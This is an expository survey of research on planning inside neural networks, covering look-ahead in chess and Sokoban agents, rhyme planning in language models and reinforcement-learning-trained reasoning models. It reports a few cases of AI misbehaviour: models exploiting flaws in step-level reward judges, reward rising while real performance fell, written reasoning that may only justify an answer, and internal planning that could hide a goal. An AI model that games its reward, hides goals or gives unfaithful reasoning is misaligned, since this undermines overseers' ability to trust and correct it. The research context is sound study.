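A critic of Jenner and colleagues made the same point more forcefully in an online debate, arguing that the network has learned patterns that extend over several moves. A strong player may recognise a typical knight sacrifice without calculating it, and a network that had stored this pattern would also need to represent the square where the rook will land. Learning such patterns would take many more examples than learning a general method, and the patterns would be less useful in unusual positions.

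The critic therefore tested the network on problems that people had composed, which look unlike ordinary games. Filtering a collection of nearly 200,000 left 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move. The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of them, but several results didn't look like calculation:

- It did better on long checkmates than on short ones, although a longer line is harder to calculate.
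- When it found the winning move, it put White's chance of winning at only about 40%, however long the mate. When it missed the move, the figure was about 30%.
- In problems where White had far fewer pieces, its estimate fell almost to zero even when it had chosen the winning move.

A player who has found a forced checkmate knows the game is won, so the network had probably not found one in most of these positions. The length of the mates is weaker evidence because, as the critic noted, composers of short problems may choose more surprising first moves, which would make those problems harder for reasons other than length.

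Jenner replied that the problems were so hard that the network often got the first move right partly by luck, because the move looked natural. He and his colleagues had removed puzzles that a weaker network could solve to avoid this. He also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength, and expected most of its weights to store patterns and knowledge. The critic accepted that the results were compatible with a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps. He and Jenner couldn't think of an experiment on which they would clearly make different predictions.

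The two sets of results are compatible, because Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles on which look-ahead was especially likely, while the critic chose problems on which it was likely to break down. Neither set of results shows how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

### When the network overrules its own solution

Later work found that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, even when it works. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same Leela network would make if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first after an earlier layer but not after the last. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved, using nearly the same selection as Jenner and colleagues.

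An earlier layer might have found the right move by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The results were similar, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The probe found the third move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. So the network had generally represented the winning line before choosing a different move.

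The network usually chose a safer move than the correct one. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues then changed the activity in a late layer to make the opponent's threats influence the network's choice less, and it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same kind of change raised its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although it also made the network fail some puzzles it had solved before.

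The training target doesn't explain these mistakes. The network learns to imitate the choices of Leela's tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it preferred the right move in 99.4% of them. The network's preference for safe moves probably helps in most games but hurts in these unusual positions.

This makes it harder to describe the network as a planner. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player a better chance of winning from the position after the right move than from the position after the move it chose. A program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would have chosen correctly. Look-ahead seems to be one influence on the network's choice, alongside habits that can outweigh it.

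### What the two games have in common

The Sokoban agent is the clearer case. Model-free training from random weights, without human examples, produced a procedure that works out routes, drops the ones that fail and controls the agent's moves. This contradicts the idea that only something like evolution's long outer search can produce a planner. Leela's network provides evidence of look-ahead in selected positions but not of a general search. It is also weaker evidence about what training can discover unaided, because a hand-written search produced the training data.

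People also gave both networks a layout that suits their game. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* suggests that the DRC agent's grid-like memory helped it develop something like a model of Sokoban. Leela's transformer likewise treats each square as a separate unit. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a more standard convolutional network, and early results from a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man. But convolutional networks are also built around grids, and Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

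Both games have exact rules, show the whole board and are unusually hard to play well without thinking ahead. Few practical tasks are like this. An agent that books a trip, for example, can't see everything that matters, and nobody can give its network one memory cell for each thing that might go wrong.

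## Signs of planning inside language models

Predicting text seems to need less look-ahead than Sokoban or chess, because pretraining rewards a language model only for the next token. But the right next token sometimes depends on a later one. "Someone who handles financial records is" could continue with "an accountant" or "a bookkeeper", so a model that has already selected "accountant" should write "an" first.

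Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use this example to define planning that a model does inside its network instead of writing it out in a chain of thought, the text that some models produce before an answer. It has two parts:

- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a later word, and this causes it to write that word.
- Backward planning: the same representation also shapes the words that lead up to it, as when the model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming.

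Under one definition, a model plans only if it does both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, the model's representation of a later word causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also affects the words leading up to it. After reading "The capital of Texas", for example, a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This is forward planning without backward planning, because the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called.

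### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had written most of the line freely and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

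The numbers inside a language model are hard to interpret because each helps to represent many things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to translate them into "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the passages that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. At the line break, before Haiku began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

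When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme had changed to suit the new ending, which is evidence of backward planning. The researchers also added features for words the model had not planned. After a first line about moonlight, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time.

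Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Outsiders can't check, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for testing models whose weights anyone can download.

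### Planning and model size

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, which have between 0.6 billion and 14 billion weights. In the simplest tasks, a model had to choose the form of a small word to suit what came after it.

The test of "a" and "an" used 458 descriptions of jobs and objects. Every model was right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a", the more common article, but the two smallest models always wrote "a". Accuracy on "an" rose with model size and passed 80% only in the largest model.

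In another task, the prompt described a group of dogs, all but one of which had left, and the model had to continue from "Now there". Models with at least 8 billion weights always chose the right verb, while smaller ones wrote things like "there are 1 dog". The smaller models got the number right but failed to use it when choosing the verb one word earlier. All the models did worse in Spanish, where they had to choose "el" or "la" to match the noun that followed, and none got more than 60% of the "la" cases right.

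In the largest model, a feature for "accountant" is active before the model writes the article, and it activates other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set such planning features to zero, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the planning features by five in cases that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, but multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Multiplying the planning features worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights, which suggests that these models have the beginnings of the same mechanism.

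The model might be treating "an accountant" as one long word, in which case it would not be planning. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where they found similar features.

The models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Given 985 first lines, the largest model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of the second line, certain features directed its attention back to the end of the first, where it got the sound to rhyme with. Amplifying these features early in the second line made most of the models produce a rhyme more than two words before the line should have ended. Some then kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

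Hanna and Ameisen also suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers compared lines written with and without this change. They removed the last word of each line and had the model fill it in while steering the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both sets of lines, so the altered lines did not lead up to that rhyme any better than the original ones. In rare cases, larger models prepared a short phrase such as "in the night".

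### Rhymes in other models

Maar and colleagues came to a much broader conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They describe implicit planning, their term for planning that a model doesn't write out, as universal.

They used 1,050 first lines with ten different rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight". To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they added

*s* = 1.5 × (*m*₂ − *m*₁)

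to its activity at the end of the first line. Here *m*₁ is the model's average activity at that point in lines with the original rhyme, and *m*₂ is the average for the new rhyme. They made the change at one token and in one layer, and chose the combination that worked best for each model.

In most models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the original rhyme normally did. The middle of the line often changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

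To test whether the second line leads up to its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. One such fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which originally ended in "trick". Every model produced the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines led to theirs.

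Steering also affected answers to questions. When Maar and colleagues steered models from an answer like "eye" towards one like "heart", all 23 models wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. Another question described seven keys, four of them lost. The researchers steered the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 from the correct answer, "3", towards "1". It then wrote "is" instead of "are" in 93% of its answers and gave the number as 1 in 58%. When they supplied the word "is" without steering, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number the model was preparing to write, as well as the verb.

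Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether open models store the coming rhyme at the line break, as Haiku seems to. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from a model's activity, and compared the probes' accuracy at the line break and one token later. A large gap means information about the rhyme is concentrated at the line break. In Gemma 3, the largest gap in any layer grew from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion weights to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion. Among the Qwen-3 models and Meta's Llama 3 models, only the largest showed a clear gap.

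Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. They ran each model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and the other in "fear", for example, and copied its activity at one position from the second run into the first. The table shows how often the model then rhymed with the second version, when they copied the activity in every layer:

| Model | Copied at the rhyme word | Copied at the line break |
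|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui tested 14 models, and only the largest Gemma 3 made much use of the information at the line break. They traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of lines. But size alone doesn't produce this mechanism, since the Llama model is more than twice as large and lacks it.

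### Why the studies disagree

The researchers disagree partly about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues treat the effect of changing a model's record of the first line's last word as evidence of forward planning. But a model that improvises must also use that word to find a rhyme, so changing the record is a bit like changing the prompt. At the line break, Maar and colleagues found strong effects only in Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and Gemma 3 with 27 billion. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2, but their result for Gemma 3 agrees, so the two studies' measurements differ less than their conclusions suggest. Neither study rules out that other models plan somewhere else, such as partway through the second line.

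The planned item also differs between the studies. Haiku had features for particular words, while Maar and colleagues mostly steered models towards a sound. When they tried to make a model choose between "light" and "night", they could change the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 and 50 in Gemma 3.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues used a stricter definition of planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). A feature must promote a particular later word, and suppressing the feature must remove that word and change both the next word and at least one word in between. They gave the carrot line to a version of Gemma 2 with only 2 billion weights, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the definition. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the model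 had apparently improvised.

The two studies also test for backward planning differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it completed the line. Strong steering could produce that rhyme after almost any words, which would make it hard to tell whether the earlier words led up to it. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so only the words of the second line could suggest the ending. Their test is probably more sensitive, but a line can pass it even if only its last few words lead up to the rhyme, as in "sun and rain". In Gemma 2, the two attention heads that contributed most to carrying the planned rhyme usually affected word choice only towards the end of the line. The two studies' results would be consistent if many models prepare the last few words of a line but few plan the whole line from the start.

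Probes can mislead with language models too. Hanna and Ameisen tested models on short stories in which the next sentence had to introduce an animal. A probe could often predict which animal a model would choose. But when the researchers replaced all the model's activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a story that led to another animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal were also rarely specific to it. In a phrase such as "a small, curious fox", many other animals would fit just as well. The growing gap in Gemma 3 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models plan more.

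Interventions also vary in strength. To change the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the new sound by seven and those for the old one by minus three, values they found by trial. Maar and colleagues used one and a half times the natural difference, at the most effective place in each model. Ma and Rui copied activity without amplifying it. A strong intervention can force a word into the text even if the model would never have planned it, or break the model altogether. Nainani and colleagues had to exclude cases in which the output became nonsense, including one where it was almost entirely the word "the".

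### From a coming word to a goal

Writing computer code is closer to practical planning, because a program has to work. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 short programming tasks that the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model could solve after instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests. They found planning in 13 tasks and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36.

In one task, the model had to write a program that arranged a list of digits to make the largest possible number. It began the program with the list's name, "digits", because it was about to sort the list. When the researchers suppressed the features for "sort", the model began differently, never sorted the digits, and wrote a program that failed.

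Before instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one task it failed, it was preparing for two formulas, one right and one wrong. Suppressing a feature for the wrong formula made the model write the correct program. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves planning that pretraining has already produced. That is plausible, but 13 tasks are very few, and the researchers chose only tasks that the tuned model could solve.

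These experiments show that a network trained to predict the next token can do more than improvise. At least some models represent a later word and choose earlier words to suit it, much as the Sokoban network extends a route backward from a target. Choosing "an" to suit "accountant" takes very little planning. The Haiku experiment is more impressive because the model prepared a whole line and represented two possible endings, though it doesn't show that the model worked out both lines and compared them.

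A plan for a rhyme also concerns only the model's own text, and nothing outside the model can interfere, because it writes every word between the plan and the rhyme. An agent that books a trip, by contrast, has to predict how prices and timetables will affect its options, and change its plan when a flight is full. These experiments don't test whether a model can do that. They also don't show that a model with little internal planning would fail at such a task, since it could write its plan down and refer back to it.

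Hanna and Ameisen want to track internal planning partly because a model that could plan internally over long stretches might pursue a hidden goal without revealing it in writing. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but they studied models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

They also suggest why pretraining may do little to encourage planning. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is penalised for that token, but the human text then supplies "an" and the model continues from there. It never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. A model trained by RL on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so RL may encourage planning more.

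## How reinforcement learning taught language models to search in writing

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for every token it writes. Any planning it does inside the network has to fit into those layers, which may be enough to prepare a rhyme but not to work through a long puzzle. A chain of thought gets around this limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can build on earlier results. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes chain of thought as a way to split a problem into parts and keep track of intermediate results.

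The number puzzle Countdown shows how a written search works. Suppose the player has to combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32. There are six pairs to start with and six ways to combine each (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), which gives 36 possible first steps. Each is followed by 18 possible second steps and then 6 third steps, so there are 3,888 sequences in all. A model that must answer at once has to pick a correct sequence without trying any. If it can write first, it may try 30 + 4 − 3 = 31, see that this is one short, and go back. It may then notice that 8 × 4 = 32, look for a way to make 8 from the other numbers, and find 30 − 25 + 3. Only the final answer counts, so the wrong attempts do no harm beyond the time they take.

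In theory, writing removes the limit. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim and He, 2024) cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer with a chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. But the proof doesn't show that training would find the necessary weights.

### Transformers that struggled to search

Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on a simple search problem. The input is a list of one-way links between points, along with a start and a goal, and the transformer has to name the next point on a route to the goal. Simple logic puzzles have the same form. For example, a proof that Alice can shiver might go from "Alice is a mammal" to "Alice is warm-blooded" to "Alice can shiver".

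How well the transformer looked ahead depended heavily on its training examples. Randomly generated maps seldom required looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a transformer trained on them did badly when it had to look five steps ahead. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced training set, with equal numbers of examples for each number of steps and no useful shortcuts. A six-layer transformer learned to solve these examples almost perfectly, on maps of up to 41 points that required looking up to 20 steps ahead.

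They also worked out how it did so. For each point, the transformer stores a set of other points reachable from it. Each layer can merge two of these sets, so the distance covered can double with each layer, from two steps to four to eight. But the transformer didn't always make the largest possible merger. A transformer trained on distances of up to 12 steps could also manage 13 and 14, but no more.

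This is look-ahead within a single pass, but it became much harder to learn as the maps grew. Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer transformers for each map size, each from a different random starting point, and almost none learned the task on the largest maps. A shortage of data can't explain this, because a program generated new examples throughout training. Larger transformers were no better at finding solutions on maps of 31 points.

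Letting the transformers write out their search helped only partly. Saparov and colleagues gave them the steps of a depth-first search so far and trained them to predict the next one. Three layers were now enough for every map size tested, since each step requires little calculation. But larger maps still made the task harder to learn. Larger transformers needed fewer examples but used more compute overall.

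These transformers were tiny compared with language models, and they learned by copying correct next steps. Saparov and colleagues say that much larger models might do better, and that a curriculum (a planned series of lessons, usually running from easy to hard) might also help. The proof by Yang and colleagues supports the second suggestion, since their small transformer learned depth-first search from reward alone when its lessons came in stages. They also prove that if the goal is more likely to be down some branches than others, and later rewards count for less, RL teaches the agent to try the more likely branches first.

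### Copying a programmed search

A more direct way to teach a model to search is to show it examples. In 2024, Lehnert and colleagues (Searchformer) and Gandhi and colleagues (Stream of Search) trained transformers on written records of searches carried out by programs. For the first Sokoban puzzle in this report, such a record might read "push right, stuck; push up, stuck; push down, then right, solved". A model trained only on solutions would get no examples of failed attempts and would not learn how to recover from one.

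Saparov and colleagues note that transformers trained to imitate a search, including Stream of Search, still did worse than the search itself. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues later wrote in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) that such methods are effective but often need carefully engineered training data. People had first programmed the searches that these transformers imitated, just as they had programmed Stockfish, which the chess transformer learned from.

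### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-documented attempt to get a language model to search without such examples is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and trained it further by RL alone. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, but did not specify how to reason. A program then checked the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running the model's code on test cases. The model earned reward for a correct result and for keeping to the required format.

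For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training rule, group relative policy optimization, scores answer *i* by comparing its reward *r*ᵢ with the rewards of the whole group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If *A*ᵢ is positive, the update makes every token of that answer more likely. If it is negative, it makes them less likely. The rule also limits how far one update can change the model and penalises it for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself. The group's average does the job of *v* in the rule that Guez and colleagues used, so there is no need for a second large network to estimate the reward. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the scores are:

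| Right answers out of 16 | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a strong effect, but a question that the model never gets right teaches it nothing.

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, and the model produced about 5.3 million answers in total. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each problem. On the hardest level of another set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

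The answers also grew much longer, although the reward didn't depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work, abandoned approaches that were failing and tried others. Guo and colleagues counted ten words that suggest this behavior, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", and found that they appeared five to seven times as often as at the start of training. Longer answers may explain part of that increase. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one algebra problem, the model interrupted itself with "Wait, wait", wrote that this was an "aha moment", and went back to the original equation.

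Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in length entirely to the model's own adaptation. This seems too strong, because at step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and they report that length and accuracy both jumped as a result. The surge in the use of "wait" came at about the same time, so the higher limit may have contributed to it. Still, nobody had written a rule for when the model should check a result or start again.

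A model can solve more problems by writing one long answer than by writing many short ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which usually answers without a long chain of thought, scored 9.3% on the AIME with single answers and only 13.4% when it took the most common of 64 answers. It writes each answer independently, so it can't use one attempt to correct a mistake in another. DeepSeek-R1, a later model that also trained on edited examples of reasoning, scored 79.8% with single answers. It wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on easy contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to searching in writing.

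DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence than R1-Zero of what reinforcement learning finds on its own. For some of DeepSeek-R1's training examples, people rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model then produced more examples in that style. Guo and colleagues warn that DeepSeek-R1's human-sounding reasoning mainly reflects these choices.

### The tree search that did not help

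Guo and colleagues had also tried to combine a language model with Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero had combined with a neural network to play board games. They prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps so the search could explore different continuations of each step. A second network, the value model, estimated how promising each partial answer was. They then trained both networks on the answers the search found, and intended to repeat the cycle.

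The researchers give two reasons why this didn't work on a large scale. The first is that a language model has too many options to search. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step. The researchers limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre answer and miss better ones.

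The second reason is that the value model has to be accurate, because it guides every step of the search. In Go, the value network improved as the program played, which improved the next round of search. Guo and colleagues could not reproduce this cycle with text, where it is hard to judge an unfinished argument. A long chain of thought makes this even harder, because the model may later take back what it has written.

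The researchers stress that their failure doesn't prove the method can't work, and they found that tree search could still improve answers after training if it had a good value model. They also had trouble with rewarding individual reasoning steps. It was hard to define a step or judge whether it was right, and the model learned to exploit errors in the judging.

These failures fit Sutton's warning about building in human ideas of how to think, although he counts search as a general method. The simpler approach let the model decide what counts as a step, when to go back and how long to continue. This evidence comes from only one company, and the report gives no scores for the tree search.

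### Habits the model already had

R1-Zero's training began with V3-Base, a model already trained on an enormous amount of human reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this included a great deal of mathematics and code, which helped V3-Base produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero's checking and backtracking might therefore have come from this text.

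As a partial test of whether the gains from RL depend on the output of earlier reasoning models, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba had released before OpenAI's o1, the first well-known reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps of RL, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and 18.1% of the 2025 problems, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. The gains therefore don't depend on such output, but Qwen2-Math-7B had still learned from mathematics written by people.

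Gandhi and colleagues studied what a model needs before RL can help. They used the same method to train two models on Countdown, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, each with 3 billion weights. Both did badly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama only 30%.

Before training, Qwen already showed four useful habits more often than Llama:

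- verification: checking a result against the target
- backtracking: giving up an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting: splitting the problem into smaller ones
- backward chaining: starting from the target and working back, as with 8 × 4 = 32.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on examples that contained them. RL then improved Llama about as much as it had improved Qwen. Examples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholders didn't help, and Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%. The model had as much room to calculate in both cases, so the benefit must have come from the habits.

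When the examples had included all four habits, RL then led Llama to use backtracking and verification more, and subgoals and backward chaining less. Qwen also went from writing comments such as "too high" to trying one combination after another until it found the answer. Counting words like "wait" would not detect this kind of search.

The habits can also come from ordinary pretraining. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on mathematical web pages selected for these habits, and it then improved as much as Qwen with RL. The experiment used only two small models and one number puzzle, which is a narrow basis for a general rule, but it is good evidence that text can supply the elements of a search before RL makes much use of them. It also supports Karpathy's view that RL needs pretraining as a starting point.

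### What the base model can do in many attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether RL lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They compared models before and after RL using pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right.

This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while the RL-trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt each, the RL-trained model wins by 70% to 2%. With 128 attempts, the base model can be expected to solve

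1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 92%

of the problems, while the other model is still at 70%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. As training went on, accuracy on a single attempt rose while the range of problems the model could solve at all often shrank.

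The base model could have reached some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge clearly. The programming tests are hard to pass by guessing.

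They conclude that the RL methods they tested make a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but don't give it new ones. Imitating a stronger model did let a model solve more problems. Guo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME after more than 10,000 steps of RL, but 72.6% after training on examples written largely with the help of DeepSeek-R1.

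### Can more reinforcement learning go further?

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and call for larger-scale RL with better exploration and tasks in which the model acts over several turns. The models they list have 7 to 32 billion weights, so R1-Zero isn't among them. One of the programming models had trained for only 832 steps, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero. Longer training could therefore have other effects, though these differences don't show that it does.

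More recently, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replied that RL with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. A curriculum might matter because, under the scoring rule, the model learns nothing from a hard problem if all 16 attempts fail. If the model first practises on problems that it solves occasionally, it may get good enough to solve the hard one once in 16 attempts, and RL can then reinforce that success. Each round of training strengthens only what the current model sometimes does, but after many rounds the model may solve problems that the original would almost never have solved.

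Yang and colleagues' small transformer improved in this way with no initial knowledge of search, but the same effect is harder to get in a language model. The shrinking range that Yue and colleagues observed suggests that ordinary RL can hinder it, because a model that concentrates on its most successful approach may stop trying the unusual ones that hard problems need.

### How much came from trial and error

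The evidence on R1-Zero suggests that the model learned most of the individual reasoning steps, including checking and backtracking, from human text. RL taught it to use those steps far more often, to continue for thousands of tokens, and to keep the combinations that led to right answers. R1-Zero is therefore weaker evidence than the Sokoban agent that trial and error can discover planning without human examples. But it handles a much wider range of problems, and nobody designed its network architecture around any of them.

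RL also gave the model more than Yue and colleagues' measure, pass@*k*, shows. A base model that finds the right answer once in 128 attempts is of little use unless somebody can pick out that answer, and pass@*k* uses an answer key to do so. R1-Zero has to choose one answer without the key. Planning requires comparing outcomes with a goal, and R1-Zero does some of this when it tries a solution, tests it and goes back. An outside program made this comparison during training, and the model learned to do part of it in its own text.

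A model's written reasoning may not fully describe its calculation. Anand and colleagues warn that it can be a justification for an answer the model reached in some other way. The placeholder experiment shows that the content of the writing affects what a model learns, but it doesn't show that every "wait" marks a real change of approach.

This stage of training was also affordable. Guo and colleagues estimated its cost at about 101,000 hours of processor time, or $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the far larger job of pretraining. The training worked because a simple program could recognise a right answer. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of the training data because proofs are hard to check automatically. When they used a trained network to judge how helpful the answers were, the model's reward went up while its performance on programming problems went down. A business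 strategy or a plan for a long journey may have no known right answer to check against, and the results of a bad plan may not appear until much later.

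## How well language models plan when tested

Programs can check the answers to many planning problems, so researchers can test language models on them without judging whether a plan sounds sensible.

### A test that a program can mark

Formal planning tests use the kind of problem that Bylander studied, in which states are lists of facts and actions have preconditions and effects. Driving a truck from Paris to Lyon, for example, requires the truck to be in Paris and a road to connect the two cities. It adds "the truck is in Lyon" and deletes "the truck is in Paris". Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, write the state after an action *a* as

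*s*′ = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

where *s* is the state before the action, del(*a*) is the set of deleted facts and add(*a*) is the set of added ones.

Researchers usually write these problems in a formal language called PDDL. A language model receives the rules of a domain (a type of problem, such as delivering packages), a starting state and the goal facts, and returns a list of actions. A checking program then simulates the actions in order. The plan fails if any action's preconditions don't hold when it is applied, or if any goal fact is false at the end.

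Hand-written planners for such problems search through possible states, usually guided by an estimate of the distance to the goal. An old way to estimate this distance is to solve an easier version of the problem in which whatever is true stays true, no matter which actions are taken. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) compared this estimate with the length of the shortest plan in three domains. The average correlation was 0.93, without any training. The paper's own network, trained to estimate difficulty, reached only 0.40, while a language model given the same information but no training for the task reached 0.83. Hand-built knowledge is therefore hard for learned methods to beat in this field.

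### The case that language models only retrieve plans

In 2023 the planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues published PlanBench, a set of formal planning tests for language models. They argued that the models retrieve and adapt patterns from their training text, and so can produce a plausible plan without predicting the effects of each action.

PlanBench includes small problems from Blocksworld, the block-stacking task. These have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). Early language models still failed most of them.

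The models did even worse on a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". The solutions stay the same, and a hand-written planner finds them as before. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper that reviews this work, says that the models' performance collapsed entirely. People would probably find the renamed version harder too, so some drop doesn't prove that the models were merely retrieving answers. A complete collapse is much harder to explain if a model works from the stated rules.

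To measure the effect of names, Debnath and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older Alibaba model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems several times, replacing more of the names each time. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced, and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or broke the rules as names were replaced. With only 40 problems, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

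Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that language models should not plan alone. They proposed a system called LLM-Modulo, in which hand-written programs check the plans that a language model suggests.

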